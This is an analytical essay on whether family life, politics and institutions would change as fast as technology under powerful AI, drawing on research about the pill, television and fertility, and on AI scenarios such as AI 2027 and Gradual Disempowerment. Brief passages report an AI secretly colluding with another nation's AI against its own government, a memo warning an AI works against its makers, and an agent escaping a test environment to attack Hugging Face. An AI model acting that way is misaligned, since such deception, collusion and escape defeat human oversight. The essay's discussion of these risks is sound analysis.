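The FDA approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and five years later 41% of married American women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Young single women mostly had to wait. Goldin and Katz (2002) explain in *The Power of the Pill* that before the late 1960s no state let a doctor prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and most states treated people as minors until 21. The states then lowered the age of adulthood at different times, usually for reasons other than contraception and often because of the Vietnam War, so economists can compare women of the same age who could and couldn't easily get the pill.

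Goldin and Katz studied about 60,000 college graduates born between 1935 and 1957. Early legal access to the pill reduced a woman's chance of marrying before 23 by two to three percentage points. The share who married that young fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the pill would explain between a quarter and just over a third of the fall.

With the pill, a woman who wanted to become a lawyer no longer had to choose between years of abstinence and the risk of pregnancy. As more people married late, waiting to marry also became safer for everyone else, including women who never took the pill, because more possible partners were still single.

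Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, studied women born from 1940 to 1955, whether or not they had been to college. Access to the pill before 21 reduced the chance of having a first child before 22 by 14–18% and raised the share of women in the workforce at ages 26 to 30 by about 8%. The pill let couples choose when to have children, but Bailey expected it to have little effect on how many they eventually had, since they had already been fairly good at reaching the family size they wanted.

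Caitlin Myers disputes much of this. In *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?* (2012), she used new data on state laws and found that the pill may have contributed to the sexual revolution but had little effect on early marriage and motherhood, while access to legal abortion substantially delayed both. She reached the same conclusion in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). Goldin and Katz's figures give this some support. When they allowed for how common abortion was in each state, the pill's effect on early marriage shrank to about one percentage point and could have been due to chance, though it recovered when they also allowed for each state's existing trend.

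If Myers is right, courts and legislatures changed the family more than the invention of the pill did. That would support the view that inventions alone leave households much as they were. It is weaker evidence that households would stay the same under Amodei's "biological freedom", which would give women more control over reproduction than the pill and legal abortion combined.

### Soap operas and smaller families

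Brazil's government never adopted a policy to limit the population, and for a time it banned advertising contraceptives. Yet the fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas of one network, Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these soap operas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

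Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. La Ferrara and her colleagues found that receiving the signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in any year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6%, about as much as two more years of schooling. The published version of their study gives a slightly smaller effect, 5%, and Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) attributes about 7% of the whole decline in fertility to television.

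The stories seem to have mattered more than the television sets. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name a child after a character in that year's serials. A rival network, which showed programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, had no clear effect on births. The effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44, who stopped having children sooner. Women under 25 didn't change their behaviour much.

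Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) found faster changes in India. They surveyed 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, and cable television reached 21 of them during that time. Where it arrived, women became more independent, less tolerant of husbands who beat their wives, and less likely to prefer sons. School enrolment rose and fertility fell.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, mostly reproduced these results from the original data, but found errors in the enrolment figures. They also found that cable made no difference to uneducated women, and that the effect on attitudes to violence shrank when they combined the survey answers in a way they thought made more sense. In Brazil the effect was strongest in poorer and less educated households, so the two studies differ on whom television influences. A woman who has learned from television what city people think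 of wife-beating may also repeat it to an interviewer even if nothing has changed at home.

### Values that moved without a machine

Values can also change quickly without an obvious push from a new invention. Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 40% in May 2009, 60% in May 2015 and 71% in 2022. The internet and television may have helped, but people did not need a new technology to change their minds.

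Support for same-sex marriage rose too quickly between 2009 and 2015 to be explained only by younger people replacing older ones, so people did change their minds. About 10% of American adults in 2015 had been under 18 in 2009. Even if all of them supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died in between had opposed it, support would have reached only about 50%.

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2023, to 65% in May 2026. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, attribute most of the fall to Republicans, 37% of whom are now in favour. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so one year's drop could be chance, but three drops in a row are less likely to be. The law has not changed so far, although the Tennessee House passed a measure that would let private citizens and organisations refuse to recognise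 same-sex marriages.

The premise that habits change only at human speed is therefore weaker protection than it sounds. A fifth of Americans switched sides on a moral question in six years without any help from AI.

### What took years and what took a generation

Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. But they were only 14% of lawyers and judges in 1980 and 30% in 2000. If a legal career lasts 40 years, a fortieth of the profession leaves each year. Even if every new lawyer were a woman, an all-male profession would need twenty years to become half female.

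The number of children that college women wanted changed as fast as enrolments. In two surveys that Goldin and Katz compare, 80% of non-Catholic college women wanted at least three children in 1963, and 29% of college women did in 1973. The surveys covered slightly different groups, but that can hardly explain a gap of 51 points.

What people want, and what they start doing at 20, can change within a few years, but the make-up of a profession or a country changes a generation later. Faster invention doesn't make lawyers retire sooner, for example. Ten years into a compressed century, most people over 40 might still be in families and careers they began before it, which fits the weak form of the picture quite well, though their children could already be planning very different lives.

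### The first ten years of living to 150

Amodei predicts in his essay that people will live to 150 and control their own reproduction. Suppose that in 2035 regulators approve one treatment that most scientists expect to let people live to 150 in good health, and another that lets women safely have children at 60. In 2045 the oldest person alive may still be no older than the current record-holder was at death. But some effects would begin as soon as people expected to live longer, and others as soon as fewer old people died.

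IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* describes "expectation effects", in which a young woman makes different plans, even before she has used any contraception, because she knows she will be able to control when she has children.

Pension funds would probably be in trouble first, because their actuaries have to estimate how long members will live. A fund that expected to pay a 65-year-old for 20 years might now have to pay for 85. If it earns 3% a year above inflation, it needs about 15 times the yearly pension to pay for 20 years and about 31 times to pay for 85. Its obligations to that member would roughly double as soon as the actuaries changed their tables, even if no one had yet lived longer than expected. Governments could raise the age at which public pensions start, but in 2023 more than a million people marched in France against raising it from 62 to 64.

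The studies of the pill suggest that young people would also put off marriage and children within a few years. If the average age of mothers rose by six months every year, half of each year's births would be postponed to later years. Births would then stay at half their usual level for as long as the delay continued, even if every woman eventually had as many children as before. From about 2040, primary schools would have half the usual number of new pupils, though women in their fifties who had another child would make up some of the difference.

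If people lived to 150, marriage would be a bigger commitment. A couple marrying at 30 would be promising to spend 120 years together, and a couple aged 60 who had expected another 25 years would have 90. Some of these older couples would presumably reconsider staying married.

Careers are harder to predict. Bailey notes that women who expected unplanned breaks from work had less reason to invest in a career. By the same reasoning, a healthy fifty-year-old with 70 working years ahead would have good reason to start medical school. But if AI eventually takes over paid work, as Amodei expects, the degree might be a waste of time.

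Longer lives would delay inheritance even if no one believed the forecasts. A daughter born when her mother is 30 inherits at 50 if her mother dies at 80, and at 120 if her mother dies at 150. Long before anyone turned 150, parents who would have died in 2037 would still be living in their houses. Children who had counted on the money to buy a home or retire would notice within the decade that it hadn't come.

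Old leaders would also stay in office. The nine judges on the US Supreme Court serve without fixed terms. If each serves for 30 years, a seat falls vacant about every three years and four months, and a president usually fills at least one in a four-year term. If they serve for 100 years, a seat falls vacant only about every eleven years, and most presidents fill none in a four-year term. Once senators understood this, the political fight over each vacancy would become fiercer, and demands for term limits would grow stronger.

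Dictatorships are more worrying because people can't vote the ruler out and often have to wait until he dies or grows too old to rule. In September 2025, when Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were both 72, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi telling Putin that people might live to 150 this century.

The effects that depend on very long lives are oddly mild by comparison. A 150-year-old could know five generations of her descendants if everyone has children at 25, but if everyone has them at 60, she would know only two, as many grandmothers do now.

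Amodei allows that it could take years to confirm the longer lifespan, which would delay some of these effects. But later births and inheritances don't depend on that confirmation. It is hard to imagine both treatments reaching the public without marriage, births and pensions changing within ten years.

### New machines in old households

Forecasters have often predicted new household technology without predicting how it would change family life. In *Miracles You'll See In The Next Fifty Years*, Kaempffert (1950), the science editor of the *New York Times*, described the year 2000 through a suburban family called the Dobsons. Jane Dobson cleans her waterproof living room with a hose, does much of her shopping by television and never needs more than half an hour to cook an elaborate meal. Kaempffert doesn't describe how she uses the time she saves. In 2000, about 60% of American women were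 in the workforce, compared with about a third in 1950. *The Jetsons* made the same mistake in 1962, giving the family a robot maid but keeping the mother a housewife.

Kaempffert imagines doctors treating old age as a disease, so that people of 70 look 40 and live to 85. He doesn't discuss when they retire or whether they remarry.

He left out social change because he counted tradition, legislation and union policies among the "only obstacles to accurate prophecy". He kept instead to inventions that laboratories were already working on, which is a sensible limit for a science editor. But he still had to describe a family living in the house, and he modeled it on a family of 1950.

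His predictions about machines were not very reliable either. He expected family helicopters, plates that dissolve in the sink, and hurricanes broken up by burning oil on the sea. The University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future* judges that he was wrong far more often than right, so his article alone can't show that families are harder to predict than machines.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a similar pattern in a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018. Most of the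 machines had arrived, but most had consequences "wildly different" from those forecast.

Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This is a problem both for people who treat a familiar society as the cautious assumption and for people who assume upheaval.

Isaac Asimov thought the important thing to predict was "not the automobile, but the parking problem; not radio, but the soap-opera", according to a passage quoted in *Asimov on Science Fiction*. The Brazilian study suggests that predictions need to go further still, because someone who foresaw the soap opera could have missed its effect on the birth rate.

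### What has lasted, and AI companions

This evidence gives some support to Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families. Goldin and Katz found that early access to the pill made almost no difference to the share of college-educated women who were married in their thirties and forties. Early access was also associated with less divorce, perhaps because people who marry later choose their spouses better. Brazilian women had fewer children, but most still had some.

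The inventions in these studies changed when people formed families, how many children they had and who earned the money. Affection, play and friendship survived all these changes, and there is no good reason to think cures for cancer would end them. Someone who cares mostly about affection can fairly say the important things stayed the same, though a woman who became a judge in 1985 might disagree.

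AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or romantic partners, could be a harder test. Earlier inventions changed the circumstances in which people looked for company, but these chatbots offer company themselves. In spring 2025, the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, but 80% of users still spent more time with their real friends.

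It is unclear whether AI companions make people lonelier. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

California lawmakers acted fairly quickly on companion chatbots, passing a law in October 2025, three years after Character.AI, the best-known service, opened to the public. Since January 2026, companies have needed a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine.

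It is too early to know whether AI companions will affect marriage or friendship between adults. A fifteen-year-old who confided in a chatbot every evening in 2025 won't turn 30, about the age at which Americans now first marry, until 2040. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, the compressed century will be over by then.

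## Scenarios in which politics and culture speed up too

Institutions move at human speed because people run them and think about as fast as earlier generations did. Several writers have described futures in which people no longer run institutions, people think faster, or frightened leaders act much faster than usual. In these futures, government, work and culture change along with the technology, and the gap in speed shrinks.

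### A White House that reacts within weeks

The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

The White House keeps up for a while by using powers it already has. When China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, the president orders cyberattacks in return. By August, officials have a plan to take data centres from rival companies under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest AI may be working against its makers, and the government sets up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain. The company's systems would have done about four years of research in that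 month.

Other institutions barely speed up. The Pentagon's purchasing rules delay its use of AI. Congress issues subpoenas, and in one of the two endings it passes some payments for displaced workers, modelled on the Covid payments. (Congress can act quickly on a simple measure, as it did when it passed the first Covid payments within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020.) New medicines move quickly through an FDA staffed partly by AI in one ending, but still move "excruciatingly" slowly in the other. Both endings have superhuman AI working in government by 2028, so the speed of the FDA looks more like a detail of the story than a worked-out forecast.

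Politics as a whole doesn't speed up in *AI 2027*. Power moves to the people who can act without asking anyone else, mainly the president and the company's leaders.

The scenario's political reactions draw on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. These exercises can suggest what a president might choose, but they are much worse at showing how long a president would take to notice the problem, because the players already know what the game is about. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the timeline as roughly their single most likely one and say their median dates were later. According to the scenario, progress during 2027 could also be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the events of January to October 2027 would last until early 2031, with a presidential election in between.

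Eli Lifland, a co-author, defended the detail in an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026). He argued that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something definite to examine, even if it is unlikely. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the scenario's account of October 2027 is not evidence that governments can react within a month.

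Some of the claims can already be checked. The scenario has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it, conceded in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A government can join the management of one company more easily than it can supervise three. The scenario's depiction of a slow Congress looks accurate so far. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that federal efforts on the safety of the most advanced AI had "yielded no wins". Most of the scenario's fast politics starts in 2027, so it hasn't been tested yet. The scenario may also influence the politics it describes, because Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

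### Quick customers and slow lawsuits

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, culture and markets react first and the law follows years later. In the scenario's 2026, high-school students use AI to build near copies of Windows in a month. The big technology companies sue, but the cases will take years. Lawyers use existing laws to keep AI out of their profession. Managers hold on to staff they no longer need, because a large department makes them look important. By the end of the year, AI can do the work of a doctor's appointment, but only Singapore and Estonia are trying this at a significant scale.

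In the scenario, governments move faster when the worry is about children or birth rates. Australia and Canada ban under-16s from talking to most AI systems that have a voice or a human-like face in 2026. South Korea bans personalised AI companions the next year, and the EU makes their users register. People who are already attached to an AI companion move to models they can run themselves. California's real law on companion chatbots arrived at about the same time as the imagined bans, but it is much milder.

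In the scenario, L Rudolf L made two good predictions about how people would react. L Rudolf L expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, with little immediate effect beyond "maths PhDs having even more existential crises than usual". OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September, Live Science reported, and most of the young mathematicians whom Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed soon afterwards said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. L Rudolf L named the wrong company, Google DeepMind, and was slightly too cautious. The next prize problems in the scenario are solved in 2027, but Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, DeepTech reported. L Rudolf L also expected employers to stop hiring new software engineers but seldom fire the ones they had, because firing is harder than not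 hiring. Hiring hasn't stopped, but firms have been taking on fewer young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Two successes are few for a scenario with hundreds of claims. But in both, a profession or a labour market changed before any legislature acted, and the optimistic essays cover these kinds of change least.

One reader objected that AI progress in the story seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that research continues at unprecedented speed, but people stop noticing the improvements because by then almost nothing is held back by a lack of intelligence. This is a real argument that society would stay familiar, but it depends on how slowly the physical world changes. The reader expected that within a year or two robot factories would be reproducing themselves about as fast as grass, and people would notice if that happened.

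### A presidential term of 35 hours

The economist Robin Hanson takes the idea of fast institutions furthest. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers learn to copy individual human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. An "em", his word for such a copy, thinks and feels like the original person, but its owner can run it faster than a brain or copy it again.

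Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, and his economy doubles every month or so. At that speed, an em would experience four years, the length of a presidential term, in about 35 hours. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but that would be a thousand years or more for the ems.

Hanson then derives new customs from ordinary economics and psychology. A firm can copy a good worker for an afternoon's task and shut the copy down in the evening, so ems need to think of this as something milder than death. Employers can always make another worker, so wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Copies of the same person trust each other, and these clans take over some of the roles of families. A message that seems instant to us is a long wait for a fast em, so ems crowd into a few dense cities, and ordinary people live elsewhere on their investments.

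In a sense, Hanson keeps the premise that institutions move at the speed of the people in them, but he speeds up the people. An em parliament could debate a bill for what felt like a year, so its laws need not be worse for being passed quickly. The problem is for people who still have biological brains, who would miss eleven months of the debate during eight hours of sleep.

The book looks poor as a forecast of which technology comes first, since AI companies have built very capable systems without copying anyone's brain. This also weakens Hanson's conclusions about customs, which rely on ems having human feelings. Nobody knows whether trained AI systems would form clans or mind being shut down. His point about speed still holds, because Amodei's powerful AI runs at ten to a hundred times human speed. At a hundred times, what takes four years at human speed takes about fifteen days.

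### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages can't ignore a general strike, but it could if most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that plots to take over.

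Each change in this process makes the others easier. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, which leaves them with more money and a reason to spend it on persuading politicians and the public to allow more replacement. AI also gives governments much more influence over what people read and believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise against these changes.

Kulveit and colleagues don't say how fast these changes would happen, but their argument removes one reason to expect them to be slow. A ministry run by AI wouldn't have to train its staff, persuade them or let them go home at night. The outward forms of politics might change last. Parliament could meet on the usual days, with the usual parties, long after its votes had stopped mattering much. An essay that treated those meetings as a sign of continuity would be badly mistaken.

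The claim that only usefulness protects people seems too strong. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work. But these people vote and have relatives who work, so they aren't a good test of a society in which hardly anyone is needed. Norway is a better test. Its government has a huge income from oil and still treats its citizens well, but the country was a stable democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that the protections have to be in place before the money arrives.

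A second weakness is that people may fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume technology keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose control. But English farm workers, who gradually lost their winter income to threshing machines, eventually started smashing them.

L Rudolf L, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, concludes that AI that replaces labour would make the people who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. A few years of rapid change could then lead to a very long period with almost none, which fits neither fast politics nor slow politics very well. In the same author's scenario, the Chinese Communist Party commits, after an internal struggle, to keeping at least a billion Han Chinese people in existence for ever, a promise a government would only consider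 once it no longer needed its people.

### Kulveit's complaint about economists

Kulveit accuses economists of the opposite mistake in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. "Post-AGI" means after the arrival of AI that can do whatever people can. Kulveit writes that an economic model reduces the world to something like ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to leave out is hard, and economists tend to leave out whatever has been stable in human economies, often without mentioning it.

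Kulveit's examples are basic. Most models assume that only people consume things, but an AI that owned property and had goals might spend money pursuing them. Models also take people's wants as given, but parents can change what a five-year-old wants fairly easily, and much cleverer AI systems might be able to do the same to adults. A model that assumes secure property rights also includes a forecast about government, because owning a house mostly means that a state records the ownership and will enforce it.

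The argument from comparative advantage shows how an assumption like this can matter. A lawyer who types faster than any typist still hires one, because time spent typing is time not spent on legal work. An AI's owner doesn't face that tradeoff if they can start another copy. An employer would then pay a person no more than it costs to run that copy. Kulveit says the theory would be consistent with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage, which at the US federal rate is less than a tenth of a cent an hour. People couldn't live on that, even though they would still have a comparative advantage. Amodei relies on comparative advantage to keep people employed in the short term, so how long that lasts depends on how soon copies become cheap and able to do a whole job.

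Kulveit shows how much hidden assumptions can matter by imagining an analysis with ten of them, each 60% likely to be true and each able to reverse the result if false. The chance that all ten are true is only 0.6%. This somewhat overstates the problem, because assumptions about governments and property tend to hold or fail together, and many wrong assumptions wouldn't reverse anything. The problem also applies to scenarios with fast politics, such as *AI 2027*, which depends on far more than ten guesses.

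In the comments, a reader asked which published conclusions fail. Forecasts of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are consumers. Kulveit named two targets and estimated the chance that their central assumptions hold: about one in a thousand for Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and one in a hundred for Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. But the essay itself doesn't examine either in detail. The criticism seems strongest for forecasts of who will own and receive what, such as Amodei's hopes for Social Security, because those depend most directly on the state staying as it is.

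Kulveit also admits that holding society fixed mostly worked for earlier technologies. People once expected instant communication and free access to knowledge to transform everything, and economists who ignored those predictions did fairly well. Anyone who expects the approach to fail for AI has to explain why AI is different. Kulveit's reason is that AI can make decisions, which earlier machines couldn't do.

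### An election and a treaty

Almost all of these writers keep elections on their usual dates. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Americans still vote in November 2028. The vice president trails badly in March, leads by five points in September after a treaty with China, and wins easily. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI and votes to give both parties equal access to it. Voters know little about the committee. When the other candidate says Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be much too slow.

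In the future that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, elections could also take place on time, but less would depend on the results. Hanson's ems (brain emulations) would need far shorter terms of office. In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI enters American politics in 2026 but doesn't become a top issue. Most of these stories change how much voters get to decide, so elections held on the usual schedule are poor evidence that politics is slow.

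A treaty is different because it has no fixed date. In the same ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss an agreement in December 2027 but do nothing. By July 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems have settled one. The Americans and the Soviets needed almost six years to get from the Cuban Missile Crisis to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty in the story comes quickly because people hardly take part in making it. It is also a decoy, since the Chinese AI has secretly made a different bargain with the American one without telling its own government.

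Most of the same authors have since imagined a treaty made by people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, as Rodriguez and Cox report.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that better inspection would produce such a deal. The two governments would still have to agree on who keeps the lead. Washington would probably reject terms generous enough for Beijing, which would see terms that protected the American lead as containment. AI could draft many compromises quickly, but that wouldn't make either government willing to accept one.

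### Governments that already use AI to write laws

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to draft laws, compare them with court rulings and public services, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up law-making by 70%, a figure it announced before the office had drafted anything. A law that would otherwise take three years to make would take about 11 months if the figure means 70% less time, or about 21 months if it means 1.7 times the speed.

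The Emirates could plausibly get much of this gain. Their rulers make the laws and the national assembly only advises them, so drafting is a large part of the work. Democracies spend more of the time getting people to agree. AI therefore seems likely to speed up law-making most in the countries where the fewest people have a say in it.

One small example from a democracy is a law passed in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and it produced one in seconds. Rosário submitted the text unchanged, without telling the other 35 councillors that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unanimously. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent. The law was harmless and popular, and it still had to go through the council like any other.

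Other governments have tried AI on different steps. In 2025, British officials tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it sorted the replies into much the same themes as people did. This saves officials a lot of reading but doesn't shorten the weeks the public needs to hear about a proposal and respond. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules, going from an idea to a text ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules needed only to be "good enough". The public could still comment on them, and companies could still sue, probably with more success if the drafting was careless.

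### Whether consent can be hurried

Governments could shorten consultation too, by letting AI write the comments as well as read them. Something like this has already happened with much cruder software. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A single college student had submitted more than seven million. The process was open to everyone, and people could submit fake comments extremely quickly, but it gave the commission very little idea of what Americans thought.

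People often accept a law they dislike because they had a chance to oppose it. They need time to hear about the proposal, argue with friends and perhaps change their minds, and a faster government doesn't give them more of it. An AI adviser could explain a bill to each voter in ten minutes, which would help a good deal. But a voter who simply followed the adviser would give the decision to whoever trained it.

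Legitimate political change can be fast. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. East Germans held a free election the following March, and Germany was reunified on 3 October 1990, less than eleven months after the Wall opened. Most East German voters had chosen parties that wanted unification, and few people have questioned the result since. They could decide so quickly partly because they were joining a state that already had a constitution, courts and a currency, and many of them had watched its television for years. A country that had to invent new institutions while AI transformed its economy would have no working example to follow.

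## Reasons for a writer to keep society familiar

Hanson and L Rudolf L show that writers can invent new customs, courts and kinds of family. Amodei and Altman mostly didn't try, perhaps because they wanted to persuade sceptical readers or protect their companies. Keeping society familiar is also good storytelling, and it can let a writer study one change at a time. If an author did it for any of these reasons, it isn't an unexamined default. It isn't a prediction either, because none of these reasons is evidence about how society will change.

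### Avoiding the "sci-fi" tone

Amodei explains his tone more openly than most authors do. He thinks people who write about radical AI futures often sound too much like science fiction, with space travel and uploaded minds like Hanson's ems, and that this makes readers take their claims less seriously. He also objects that the style brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and how social problems will turn out, though he doesn't say such technologies are impossible.

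This is a fair complaint, but a familiar society also relies on unstated assumptions. An essay in which Social Security still pays out as usual assumes a good deal about politics, and readers are less likely to notice because they are used to the program.

Some evidence suggests he is right about readers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of human extinction fail to engage the public partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the story to their own lives. Messages about lost jobs, unstable relationships or mental health raise concern more.

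The optimistic essays mostly leave out changes to work and private life, such as redundancies and divorces. A writer who wants readers to take AI seriously has a reason to leave out space colonies, but that isn't a reason to leave out these changes.

Most American voters don't seem to need a familiar society to find a forecast believable. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be bad and 25% good. An author who described social upheaval would be telling these voters something they half expect, though "somewhat different" could mean no more than a new program at work.

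### "Tame is good"

In the footnote about readers who find his forecasts tame, Amodei adds that "tame is good from a societal perspective". The footnote is both a forecast and a wish, because he gives a likely pace of change, which he says society can only just absorb, and also calls that pace good. The wish supports the forecast only if someone will keep change from going faster than that.

Readers argued about this in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter who works at Anthropic took the footnote to mean that things could go much faster, but that people probably don't want them to, so the outcome will probably be tamer. On this reading, people's wish for a tamer outcome would be a cause of it. Another commenter replied that holding back a technology with such obvious economic and military value would take unprecedented international coordination.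 A third asked how this reading fits with Amodei's view that the development of AI seems inevitable and that market forces drive it.

The Anthropic employee conceded that the essay should have made the conditions of its prediction clearer. On reflection, the employee put the chance of something far stranger, including uploaded minds, within a decade of the first powerful AI at 50–60%, which leaves a 40–50% chance of the tame decade.

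If the decade stays tame only because governments agree to slow AI down, politics has to move unusually fast. The footnote would then fit poorly with a picture of slow politics.

### Calming an anxious public

Altman doesn't explain his tone, so others have guessed at his reasons. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, interprets the June 2025 essay as a well-timed response to two pieces of bad news. Amodei had just warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew poll had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. The article suggests that people will stop resisting the future if Altman makes it feel inevitable instead of threatening.

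This is a guess based on the timing, and the newsletter cites nothing from inside OpenAI. It also partly supports Altman's thesis, because important technologies have usually taken a while to affect productivity. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher, comparing many of Altman's statements to "pitches" and objecting that his essay presents AI as having no real downsides because people get used to things. That criticism isn't quite fair, since the essay expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

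In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The interview came out within days of an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman thinks the singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal. An ordinary-looking 2026 is therefore no evidence against him, but it doesn't support his forecast of a gentle 2030s either, because 2026 would look the same if the upheaval were still to come.

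### Which futures people will work for

Amodei also wants to give people hope. He writes that fear is "not enough" as a motive and that people need something to rally around. Psychologists have studied which pictures of the future motivate people in this way, and their results pose a problem for an essay about cures.

Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, ran eight studies with 595 people in total. They asked participants to imagine the society of 2050 after a particular change, such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or success against climate change. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in things like crime, technology, and people's values and character. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' current support for the change. Across the different changes, only the rating of whether people would be warmer and more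 moral was consistently associated with support.

This is a correlation, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who already wants marijuana legalised may imagine nicer people in 2050 for that reason. The studies were also small, averaging about 74 people each. Bain still gave practical advice, telling Raw Story in *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) that campaigners should build community into their proposals. His example was Salina, a very conservative city in Kansas, where a group persuaded residents to save energy by talking about improving the city instead of about climate change.

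Later research supports this. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports that imagining a sustainable future makes people more willing to act, but the effect depends on whether they like that future. Stressing benefits such as stronger communities helps. On AI, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that the argument "AI is dehumanizing" tested much better than "AI is making people dumber", partly because users didn't think it was making them dumber.

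Experiments can provide better evidence about cause. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues began with 124 people in three groups. One group imagined an ecologically friendly city with clean energy and just enough for everyone, another imagined a technologically advanced city with immense energy supplies, and the third was a control group. The green city tended to make people who liked it want to work for social change, while the high-tech city was associated with low motivation even among people who liked it. With about 41 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

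Fernando and colleagues think the difference lies in whether ordinary people feel they can contribute. Many people assume that technology will advance anyway, and few of them can help to invent it. Amodei avoids the tone of science fiction, but most of his essay is still about abundance that scientists and machines create. If he wants to rally readers, he might do better to tell them what they could do about pensions or the courts. (Some of his readers run governments and laboratories, so they may feel less helpless than the people in the experiment.)

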